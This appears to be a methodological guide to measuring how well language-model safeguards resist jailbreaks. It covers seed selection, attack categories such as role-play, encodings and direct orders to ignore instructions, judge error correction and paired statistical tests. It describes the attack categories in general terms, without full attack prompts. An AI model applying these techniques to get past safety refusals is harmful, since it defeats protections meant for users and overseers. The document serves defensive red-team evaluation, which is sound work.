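For attacks on safeguards, seed prompts take the place of clean tasks. A good seed is harmful enough that the system should refuse it, and the system usually does refuse it without an attack. If the system already complies with the plain request, its compliance under attack doesn't show that the attack worked.

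Maple and colleagues chose seeds with both conditions in mind, starting with about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate, a general safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They sent these to 12 models and kept the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two, which is some evidence that the request can lead to harm. They then ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had responded safely and kept the top 75 for each type of hazard. Two people picked 24 of each 75, preferring short, direct requests that would survive being rewritten in many ways. With 11 hazards, this gave 264 seeds. The researchers left out a twelfth category, specialised advice, because a response there needs only a disclaimer to be acceptable, and someone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.

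A team that copies this method should take its baseline from a fresh run on the chosen seeds, not from the screening run. Models vary from one response to the next, so the system will have refused some of the chosen seeds only by chance. A few of these will succeed when sent again, and if the screening run is the baseline, the unchanged system will appear to have become weaker.

Maple and colleagues classified attacks by how they work into eight categories, including role-play and templates, wrappers that demand a structured output, encodings, and direct orders to ignore earlier instructions. They implemented twelve attacks, with at least one from each category, but left one out of the results because the automated judge could not handle it. Most attacks have several settings, so the researchers tried these on about 15 separate prompts against three models and kept the settings that succeeded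 most often. They could not always reproduce the success rates in the original publications, partly because newer models resist old attacks and partly because researchers define success differently. A team should therefore test an attack before including it in the baseline.

The average rate of unsafe responses depends strongly on the mix of attacks. In the final results, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time and structured wrappers 32.8%, while encodings, direct orders and small alterations to the text each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. If a test is split evenly between a category at 35.7% and one at 12.0%, the average is about 24%. If three-quarters of the prompts come from the first category, the average rises to about 30%, even though the system and the attacks are the same. The team should fix the mix in advance and report each category separately.

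Some attacks are fitted to a particular target by a program that keeps rewriting the attack prompt until it works. Maple and colleagues had a rule to exclude any model that helped create the attacks, since it would be at a disadvantage. They found after testing that they had broken this rule for Qwen 2.5 7B, and warn that its measured weakness may be exaggerated. Similarly, a before-and-after comparison unfairly favours the new system prompt if the team fits its attacks to the old one and then replays them against the new one. To avoid this, the team can prepare the attacks on an unrelated model, or search for new attacks against each prompt with the same number of attempts.

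### The Resilience Gap

Maple and colleagues used the same settings for the plain and attacked versions of each seed. The overall share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a Resilience Gap (the loss of safe responses) of 7.57 percentage points. The gap varied widely by hazard.

| Hazard | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe when plain (%) | Unsafe under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
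| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
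| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

Violent crimes and weapons have the lowest unsafe rates on plain requests and the largest gaps between plain and attacked rates. Maple and colleagues explain that models most reliably refuse open requests about these two hazards, so an attack has more refusals to undo. Unsafe rates differ much less between hazards under attack, ranging from about 15% to 23%, so the size of the gap depends more on how the models treat plain requests than on how they behave under attack. A test of plain requests alone would have ranked violent crimes as the safest area, but two other hazards had lower unsafe rates under attack.

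The figures may be unreliable because the seeds are not a random sample of harmful requests, each plain rate comes from only 24 seeds per model, and the automated judge makes many errors.

The gap can also mislead when a team compares a system before and after a change. If the rate of unsafe responses rises from 2% to 10% on plain seeds and from 20% to 22% on attacked seeds, the system has become worse on both, but its Resilience Gap has shrunk from 18 points to 12. A baseline should always report both rates as well as the gap.

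### What a negative gap can mean

The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points. Among the five larger ones, GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps. These three gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when given the same requests in plain form.

This might mean that the models detected the attacks and refused. Developers can train a model to detect the typical features of a jailbreak, and such a model may be more likely to refuse a disguised request than an open one. This helps protect against known attacks, but the model may also refuse harmless requests phrased like a jailbreak and miss new kinds of attack.

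It might also mean that the models failed to understand the attacks. Maple and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models below some threshold of capability are safe from encoded attacks only because they cannot decode them. This explanation seems less likely for three large, recent models than for small ones, though some attacks are hard to follow for models of any size. Fine-tuning can therefore raise a model's ASR on encoded attacks by making it more capable, even if its safeguards are no weaker, or lower the ASR by damaging the model.

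Another possible explanation is that the judge misclassified some replies. Some attacks ask the model to reply in code or in an unusual format, and a judge that cannot interpret the reply may label it safe. Maple and colleagues say that their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

A team can separate these explanations for its own system by putting a harmless request inside the same attack. For example, a role-play or encoding that normally contains a request for a fraudulent invoice can contain a request for an ordinary one. If the system answers the harmless version properly, it has understood the format, so it probably refuses the harmful version because of the harm. If it refuses both, it is reacting to the format. If it produces nonsense or answers a different question, it has probably failed to follow the prompt. To check for the third explanation, someone has to decode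 and read a sample of the responses that the judge marked safe.

### Controls

A system can resist attacks by refusing every request, and repeatedly adding warnings to its system prompt can bring it close to doing so. Each baseline therefore needs to include prompts that the system should help with.

The ordinary tasks are the first of these controls. They should come from the product's real work and have answers the team can check. Some should be long and difficult, because a system that has become too cautious often still handles short, routine requests well.

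Harmless look-alikes, which test for over-refusal, share words or subject matter with the harmful seeds but deserve an answer. The most informative ones are each paired with a seed. If the seed asks how to forge a supplier's invoice, its partner can ask how to tell whether one is forged. Before testing, two people should judge whether the product ought to answer each look-alike, and the team should drop any that either thinks it shouldn't answer. Otherwise, a change in the refusal rate may reflect doubtful requests rather than a worse system.

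The plain seeds also serve as a control, because they show how the system treats harmful requests without an attack. If the rate of unsafe responses rises by ten points on both plain and attacked seeds, the system has probably become more willing to help with harm in general. If the rate rises only on attacked seeds, the change has made the system easier to trick. A clearer instruction about what to refuse might fix the first problem, while the second may need a filter or different training.

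It is best to read the controls together. If ASR falls from 20% to 5% while refusals of look-alikes rise from 3% to 30%, the system has mainly started refusing more often. The improvement is much more likely to be real if look-alike refusals and task scores are unchanged and the system still answers harmless requests inside the attack formats.

### Development and sealed prompts

People who can see the test prompts will adapt to them, even if they try not to. An engineer who notices that pirate role-plays defeat the assistant will add a line about pirates to its instructions. The ASR on those prompts will fall, but it may not fall on role-plays about wizards. The team therefore needs to split its prompts into a development set, which anyone may study, and a sealed set, which nobody working on the change may see.

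Maple and colleagues chose attack settings on one set of prompts and produced their results on another. They also keep the attacks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on those attacks without making the models more robust in general. Their seed prompts come from the public part of AILuminate, but they intend to use its hidden part in future. A smaller team that uses public prompts should also write some of its own, since the public ones may be in the model's training data.

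A team should divide its prompts by seed, not individually. Suppose it has 300 seeds and ten attacks, which makes 3,000 attacked prompts. If it shuffles these and sets half aside, almost every seed will have versions in both parts, and the sealed prompts will contain requests that the engineers have already seen. It is better to put 100 seeds, with all their versions, in the development part and 200 in the sealed part, choosing them at random within each hazard so that both parts have the same mix of hazards. Near-duplicates should stay together, and so should each seed and its harmless look-alike. The team should split the ordinary tasks in the same way, keeping each task with its perturbed versions.

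Splitting the seeds shows only whether protection extends to new requests. To test whether it also extends to new attacks, the team can keep one or two categories of attack out of the development part. For example, the development part might contain role-plays and direct orders, while encodings appear only in the sealed part. The team should keep the results for familiar and unfamiliar attacks separate, since a system can improve on the first and get worse on the second. The team can split perturbations the same way, for example by using quotation marks in the development part and newlines in the sealed part.

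The team should use only development prompts for anything it adjusts, including the attack settings, the judge's instructions, the prompt optimiser's examples and the fine-tuning data. The old system still has to answer the sealed prompts before the change, to provide a baseline for later comparison. A colleague outside the project can run that test, store the responses and give the engineers only the totals.

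Sending sealed prompts to a hosted model also gives the provider a copy. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models in this release, partly to control who kept the data. A team that uses a hosted model should check how long the provider stores requests and whether it trains on them. If it does, the test prompts may end up in the next version's training data.

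## Scoring the responses and allowing for judge errors

An attack test can produce thousands of responses, so most teams rely on automated judges. The validity requirement of Chouldechova and colleagues implies that a judge's mistakes matter most to a before-and-after comparison when they change with the system.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword rule. It searches each response for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. It takes very little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same response, but it doesn't check whether the response contains anything harmful. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 287 refusals that a keyword rule had scored correctly and added the sentence "Here is the information you asked for" to the start of each. The rule then marked all 287 as unsafe.

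A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to mark text as safe or unsafe. Companies also use such classifiers as live filters. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) compared four classifiers on 100 responses, half of them judged harmful by a majority of human reviewers. The classifiers missed between 2% and 50% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the harmless ones.

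A rubric judge is a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions. One widely used rubric, StrongREJECT, asks whether the response refuses, and how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. If *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings are *a* and *b*, the score is

(1 − *r*)(*a* + *b* − 2)/8.

Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success, so ratings of 3 and 3 fall just short and ratings of 3 and 4 pass. Maple and colleagues use a judge that looks for a refusal, decodes the response if necessary, and then gives two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how far the response treats the harm as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a response counts as unsafe if either rating is 2.

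Researchers usually check other judges against human reviewers, but human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they disagree. When nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses for Maple and colleagues, their agreement on the final verdict was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two ratings the verdict was based on.

### How far the judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with a keyword rule, a trained classifier and a rubric judge. The table gives the share of requests on which each judge found a success. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which they repeated plain requests to Llama 2 7B.

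| Test | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Plain requests, 100 responses each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the keyword rule and the least successful according to the rubric judge. Much of the gap comes from responses that only translate the request back into English. The researchers found 31 of these among the 50 final responses they reviewed from one model, Vicuna. The keyword rule counts them as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help the attacker.

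The classifier found no successes for nested fiction but far more than the rubric judge for translation, so it is not simply stricter. Part of the disagreement may come from how the study chose responses to score. When an attack produced several responses, a separate model picked one for the classifier, while the rubric judge scored them all and the highest score counted.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right. Nobody had checked this rubric judge against human labels, and the model behind it had also helped to construct two of the attacks. Some informal evidence supports the rubric judge. One of the researchers read responses from the repeated-request experiment and estimated that about 42% of the requests had produced a real success, which is much closer to the rubric judge's 50% than to the other two figures.

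### Style and judge errors

A new system prompt often changes an assistant's tone or format, and either change can affect a judge's verdicts. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 responses, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, in other styles. New human labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. When the responses read like stories, a HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, or 12 more misses. Llama Guard 3's false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%, but that is only three more false alarms and may be due to chance.

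Zhou and colleagues added fixed text before or after otherwise unchanged responses. A brief refusal placed before a harmful response made GPT-4o mini reverse 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.4%. Scoring each response three times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped, because most of the errors recurred. A rubric with instructions to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content reduced GPT-4o mini's reversal rate to 1.7%.

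Apologies can also bias a judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer, when the only difference was an added apology. The right answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the response with the apology. A judge's agreement with human labels did not reliably predict how well it resisted superficial changes like this.

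Responses to attacks can be even harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of four automated judges against 6,642 human-labelled responses, most of them produced under attack. On a balanced subset, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly above chance, and it varied by attack, target model and topic. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to repeated plain requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's responses. In tests by Eiras and colleagues, the same classifier was right 83% of the time.

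The audit probably exaggerates how badly these judges would perform in an ordinary test. To save labelling effort, the researchers showed people only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated about 78% of these harmless. The sample therefore leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, and it contains unusually many responses that automated judges misclassify.

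Adding more judges only partly corrects judge errors. The audit found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined carefully chosen judges, which improved accuracy and reduced sensitivity to irrelevant wording, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to it.

### Correcting the measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successful. If θ is the true success rate, then

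expected measured ASR = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

When few attacks succeed, false positives can outnumber the real successes. If θ is 2%, TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 5%, the judge correctly counts 1.8% of responses as successes and mistakenly counts another 4.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes, independently each time, it will report a success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if no attack works. A team measuring an any-of-*K* ASR therefore has to check the judge's accuracy on whole sets of *K* responses, not just on single ones.

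Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

θ = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and estimate the two error rates from a sample that people have labelled.

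The correction depends on three conditions:

- TPR must be greater than FPR. If they are equal, the denominator is zero, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly excludes, and the verdicts contain no information about θ. If they are only 0.1 apart, an error of one point in the measured ASR becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one.
- The error rates in the labelled sample must also hold for the responses being corrected. The share of successful attacks may differ between the two sets.
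- The human labels must be right, because the formula treats them as the truth.

The labelled sample adds uncertainty of its own. Let *M* be the measured ASR from *n* independent responses, and suppose people have labelled *m*₁ successful and *m*₀ failed attacks. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[*M*(1 − *M*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

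When θ is small, the middle term usually dominates, so it is most important to know how often the judge flags failed attacks.

### A false rise after a new prompt

Suppose a team rewrites its system prompt, and 5% of attacks truly succeed both before and after the change. The judge catches 90% of the successes each time. With the old prompt, the assistant refuses briefly, and the judge mistakes 2% of failed attacks for successes. With the new prompt, the assistant gives longer answers, and the judge mistakes 8% of failed attacks for successes.

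| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge counts | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts | 0.02 × 95% = 1.9% | 0.08 × 95% = 7.6% |
| Measured ASR | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Corrected with each prompt's own error rates | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Corrected with the old prompt's error rates | 5.0% | 11.5% |

The measured ASR nearly doubles although the system's robustness has not changed. Running more prompts would only make the team more confident in the false result. Reusing the old error rates makes the apparent rise slightly larger, at 6.5 points instead of 5.7.

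The same problem can hide a real loss of robustness. If the true ASR doubles from 5% to 10% while the judge's FPR falls from 8% to 2%, the measured ASR falls from 12.1% to 10.8%.

Length alone may not change a judge's errors. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant made responses longer without changing their meaning, none of their 11 judges shifted its preference between two models by more than about 2.5 points. But their judges compared pairs of responses, and a longer answer from a real assistant usually adds content, such as background on the forbidden topic. A team therefore has to measure the error rates again to know whether longer responses have changed them.

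*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of how sharing error rates between models can mislead. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, graded Gemma's answers much less reliably, with a difference between TPR and FPR of only 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's. In its raw verdicts, Gemma trailed by 12.7 points. Correcting those verdicts with one set of error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

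Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method did better by starting from the human labels and using the judge's verdicts only to refine them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 or 15 points, about three times the true difference. No correction makes up for a judge this poor, so a team with one needs a better judge or many more human labels.

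### An impossible result

Maple and colleagues checked their judge against 859 human-labelled responses. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, so its TPR was 0.836 and its FPR 0.379. In the full test, it marked 18.65% of attacked responses as unsafe. The corrected rate is

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) = −0.42,

or −42%, which is impossible. Even if every response had been safe, a judge with an FPR of 37.9% would have marked about 37.9% of them as unsafe.

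The error rates from the labelled set therefore cannot apply unchanged to the full test. If the judge flags unsafe responses at least as often as safe ones, its FPR cannot be higher than the share of all responses it flags. Apart from sampling error, its FPR was then at most 11.08% on the plain seeds and at most 18.65% on the attacked responses, less than half the figure from the labelled set. If the FPR was higher on attacked responses than on plain ones, part of the 7.57-point Resilience Gap comes from the judge's errors.

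A different mix of responses could produce this result even if the judge's error rate for each kind of response stays the same. Suppose the judge flags 2% of plain refusals and 50% of safe responses that are harder to classify, such as stories or half-answers. If the harder ones make up three-quarters of the safe responses in the labelled set, the FPR there is 38%. If they make up only a tenth in the full test, the FPR is 6.8%, and with the same TPR the corrected rate is a plausible 15%. These proportions are invented, but the two sets did differ. The labelled responses came from 15 seeds, 10 attacks and 12 systems, while the full test used 264 seeds, 11 attacks and 8 systems. Maple and colleagues also noticed that the human labels varied more with the system that wrote the response than with the person labelling it.

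A wrong correction often looks reasonable, so it is lucky that this one gave an impossible result. If the judge had marked 45% of responses as unsafe, the published error rates would have given a corrected rate of 16%, whereas an FPR of 6.8% would have given 50%. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1, which is sensible when chance pushes an estimate slightly out of range. But a program that turned −42% into 0% without a warning would hide the evidence that the error rates do not fit the data.

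### Labelling the old and new systems

A team should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each system it compares, using a human-labelled sample of that system's responses. It should label the old system's sample before the change, to check the judge and establish the baseline. After the change, people should label a shuffled mix of old and new responses. The team should not rely only on the earlier labels for the old system, because reviewers' standards can drift over a few months.

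The reviewers should not know which system wrote a response, which attack produced it or what the automated judge decided. The plain seed prompt and the response are usually all they need to judge the harm. Two people should label each response independently, and a third should settle disagreements. Reviewers may still recognise the new system if it writes noticeably longer answers. The team can ask them to guess which system wrote each response, and should report the result if they are right much more than half the time.

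A random sample contains few successes when the ASR is low. Sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately and weighting the results is more efficient. Suppose the new system in the worked case gave 3,000 responses and the judge flagged 363. People check 100 of the flagged responses and find 37 real successes, which suggests about 134 among all 363. They also check 300 of the 2,637 unflagged responses and find two successes, which suggests about 18 among all 2,637. The estimated true rate is therefore 152 out of 3,000, or 5.1%. This calculation does not assume that the judge's error rates carry over from any other set. The estimate is still rough, because each success among the 300 unflagged responses represents about nine in the full run.

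The team can calculate TPR and FPR from the same weighted counts, separately for each system. If there are enough labels, it should also calculate them for each category of attack, because an average can hide a judge's failures on one format. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates, the difference between them and how much that difference changes from one system to the other, all with confidence intervals. If the interval for the change excludes zero, the team should not use the same error rates for both systems, but an interval that includes zero does not prove that doing so is safe.

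The team should store every response with the judge's full output, including responses the judge could not score. If it changes the judge's model, instructions or threshold, it needs to rescore both the old and the new responses. Running the new judge on the responses people have already labelled gives its error rates without more human labelling. Rescoring a fixed set of labelled responses at each measurement will show whether a hosted judge's verdicts have changed.

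The judge that produces the final score should also be separate from any model that guides the search for attacks. An attack program that keeps the responses its judge marks as successful will tend to collect ones the judge has marked wrongly. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries many random variations of a request had the highest measured attack success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

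## How many prompts and repeats are needed

Even with a perfect judge, a measured attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on chance. The system may respond differently to the same prompt each time, and another equally good set of prompts would give a different rate. Repeating prompts reduces only the first kind of variation, so a team needs to know how large each kind is before deciding whether to add prompts or repeats.

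### Response noise and prompt noise

Let *A* equal 1 if an attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of such a score into two parts:

Var[*A*] = Var over prompts of E[*A* | prompt] + average over prompts of Var[*A* | prompt].

The first part is prompt noise, which arises because some prompts succeed more often than others and the test contains only a sample of them. The second is response noise, which arises because the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If prompt *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, prompt noise is the variance of the *pᵢ* and response noise is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). With *n* independent prompts and *K* responses to each, the standard error of the average success rate is

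√[(prompt noise + response noise / *K*) / *n*].

More prompts reduce both prompt noise and response noise, while more repeats reduce only response noise. When every request is equally likely to succeed, all the noise is response noise. When each request either always succeeds or always fails, all the noise is prompt noise, and repeating the requests adds no information.

Two tests with the same average score can differ greatly in how much difficulty varies between questions and how much answers to the same question vary. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about whether an argument is valid, difficulty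 varied less and answers to the same question varied more.

Setting the temperature to 0 pushes each *pᵢ* towards 0 or 1, which reduces response noise but may not eliminate it. If the average success rate stays the same, prompt noise grows by the same amount. Wang observed this on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning. Response noise was larger than prompt noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total hardly changed. Suppose each of two systems always gives the same response to a given prompt, and attacks succeed on 50 of 100 prompts with one system and 52 with the other. Repeating the test on the same prompts would give the same counts, but another 100 prompts of the same kind could easily give 47 and 45, because the standard deviation of each count is about 5.

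NIST distinguishes a system's accuracy on the fixed list of questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An interval for accuracy on the list needs to cover only response noise. An interval for accuracy on the population is wider because it must also cover prompt noise. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the list but not on the population. A team that is worried about requests it hasn't thought of needs the wider interval.

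### What pairing and averaging gain

If two systems, *A* and *B*, respond to the same prompts, the variance of the difference on a prompt is

Var[*A* − *B*] = Var[*A*] + Var[*B*] − 2Cov[*A*, *B*].

The covariance is large when the same prompts tend to succeed against both systems, which is likely when one is a modified version of the other. Only a paired comparison takes advantage of this. Wang calculated the gain from pairing on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, for a typical pair of models that each get about half of them right.

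| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for *p* < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many responses | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one response per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many responses | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The last column shows the smallest difference a team has to observe. If the true difference is exactly that size, the observed one will fall below it by chance about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times the value in the column, or roughly 3 to 6 points in the last row. Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, so the gain for attacks may be different.

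Averaging over the responses to each prompt gives a more precise estimate of the one-shot ASR. For an any-of-*K* ASR, each repeat requires another *K* responses.

The gain from repeats levels off. Suppose that, for the difference between two systems, prompt noise is 0.01 and response noise is 0.03. With 400 prompts and one response from each system, the standard error is 1.0 point. Five responses per prompt reduce it to 0.63 points, and more repeats cannot reduce it below 0.5. Using 2,000 different prompts with one response each would require the same number of responses and reduce it to 0.45. New prompts are therefore better if the team can write them, and repeats are useful when good prompts are scarce. In Wang's data, response noise was usually larger than prompt noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, so a few repeats often reduce the standard error considerably.

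### Measuring the noise floor

The team finds the noise floor by running the full baseline twice on the unchanged system and comparing the verdicts prompt by prompt. Suppose attacks succeed on 20 of 400 prompts in the first run and 22 in the second, with seven new successes and five new failures. The ASR rises by only half a percentage point, but 12 verdicts change.

The number of changed verdicts is more informative than the difference in ASR, which could have been zero by luck. If *f* of *n* verdicts change between two runs of the same system, the standard error of the difference in ASR is about (√*f*)/*n*. Here, 12 of 400 verdicts changed, so the standard error is (√12)/400, or 0.87 points, and two runs of an unchanged system should differ by more than 1.7 points only about one time in 20. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, estimating response noise from the five overall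 scores gave an estimate with about 500 times the variance of one based on the results for each question.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested 40 configurations of two open models twice without changing them. In each run, every configuration answered the same 180 questions about whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A team that finds far more false alarms than this probably has a mistake in its analysis or a system that changed between runs.

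The conditions of the two runs should differ as much as those of the baseline and the later measurement will. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different server instances, its scores varied by up to about 3 points. Two consecutive runs on one server could miss this variation. The team should also score each run afresh, so that the noise floor includes any inconsistency in the judge. It should decide in advance whether the baseline will be the first run or the average of both, because it may otherwise be tempted to choose whichever is more convenient.

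Because both runs use the same prompts, the noise floor contains no prompt noise. A difference well above it shows that the new system behaves differently on these prompts, but not necessarily on others.

### A paired test on 400 prompts

Suppose the team changes its system prompt and sends the same 400 attacked prompts, each from a separate seed, again. Attacks succeeded on 20 of the prompts before the change and 27 after.

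| | New system: attack fails | New system: attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system: attack fails** | 368 | 12 |
| **Old system: attack succeeds** | 5 | 15 |

The attacker gains 12 new successes and loses 5 earlier ones, so the net regression is (12 − 5)/400, or 1.75 percentage points. This equals the rise in ASR from 5% to 6.75%.

The exact version of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, works as follows.

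1. Set aside the 383 prompts on which both systems had the same result, since they do not favour either system. That leaves 17.
2. Assume that the change made no difference overall. Each of the 17 is then equally likely to be a new success or a repaired one, like the toss of a fair coin.
3. Calculate the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 5 in that direction. Of the 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible sequences of 17 tosses, 9,402 have 12 or more heads, so the chance is 0.072.
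4. Double it, because a split of 5 to 12 would have been equally surprising. The two-sided *p*-value is 0.14.

If the change had made no difference, a result at least this uneven would therefore turn up about one time in seven. That is weak evidence of harm, and it is certainly not evidence of no harm. The standard error of the difference is

√[(12 + 5) − (12 − 5)²/400] / 400,

or 1.03 points, which gives an approximate 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.8 points. Without pairing, the standard error would have been 1.66 points. The noise floor tells much the same story, since 12 verdicts changed between runs even when the system stayed the same. Whether a loss of up to 3.8 points is tolerable depends on the non-inferiority margin.

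Other versions of the test give somewhat different *p*-values. On these counts, the common large-sample version gives 0.09, and a version with a continuity correction gives 0.15. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared five versions on simulated data and found that all had false alarm rates close to the intended 5%. The exact and corrected versions detected a real difference slightly less often, about 76% of the time against 79%. The choice can still decide a close case. For two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, the large-sample version gave a *p*-value of 0.049 and the exact one 0.054. A team should therefore choose its version before seeing the results.

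If each prompt has several responses, there is no single verdict to compare, so the team can calculate the difference in success rate for each prompt and use a paired bootstrap. This means drawing 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing the same prompt to be drawn more than once, and averaging their differences. After several thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the 95% confidence interval.

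### When attacks rarely succeed

If no attack succeeds, the usual standard error is zero, even though the true ASR is still uncertain. It is better to calculate how high the true ASR could be without making this result surprising. If the true ASR is *p*, the chance that 100 independent prompts all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so the upper 95% bound is about 3%. For *n* prompts, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the ASR is below 1% therefore takes about 300 prompts without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

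Low success rates also make it hard to detect a change. If attacks never succeeded before the change and succeed on five prompts after it, the exact paired test gives a *p*-value of 0.06, whether the team ran 100 prompts or 10,000. At least six verdicts have to change, all in the same direction, before the *p*-value can fall below 0.05. But a prompt that now yields working instructions for a weapon is a problem whatever the *p*-value, so the team should read every new success when there are only a few.

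A rate based on only a few unsafe responses is imprecise. In the jailbreak benchmark of Maple and colleagues, the lowest rate of unsafe responses was 1.56%, for plain requests about violent crimes. With 24 seeds and eight systems, that would be three of 192 responses. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.3%, the rate at which three or more unsafe responses would have a 2.5% chance, to 4.5%, the rate at which three or fewer would have that chance.

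Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the 192 responses as independent. All eight systems received the same 24 seeds, and a seed that gets an unsafe response from one system is more likely to get one from another. The three unsafe responses might come from three different seeds or from a single badly chosen one, so a new set of 24 seeds could give a very different rate. Maple and colleagues describe the 24-seed baseline as the smallest sample in their pipeline and the easiest to enlarge. With so few unsafe verdicts, one or two judge errors would also change the rate considerably.

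### Several prompts from one seed

The same problem arises whenever a team makes many prompts from each seed. Applying 11 attacks to each of 24 seeds and sending the resulting prompts to eight systems produces 2,112 responses, but they come from only 24 separate requests.

Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts per seed and ρ is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variance that lies between seeds. If ρ is 0, prompts from the same seed are as informative as prompts from different seeds. If ρ is 1, they all give the same result and the extra ones are worthless. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. For the 192 responses about violent crimes, an invented but plausible ρ of 0.3 gives a design effect of 3.1. They are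 then worth about 62 independent responses, and the interval widens to roughly 0.04% to 8.7%.

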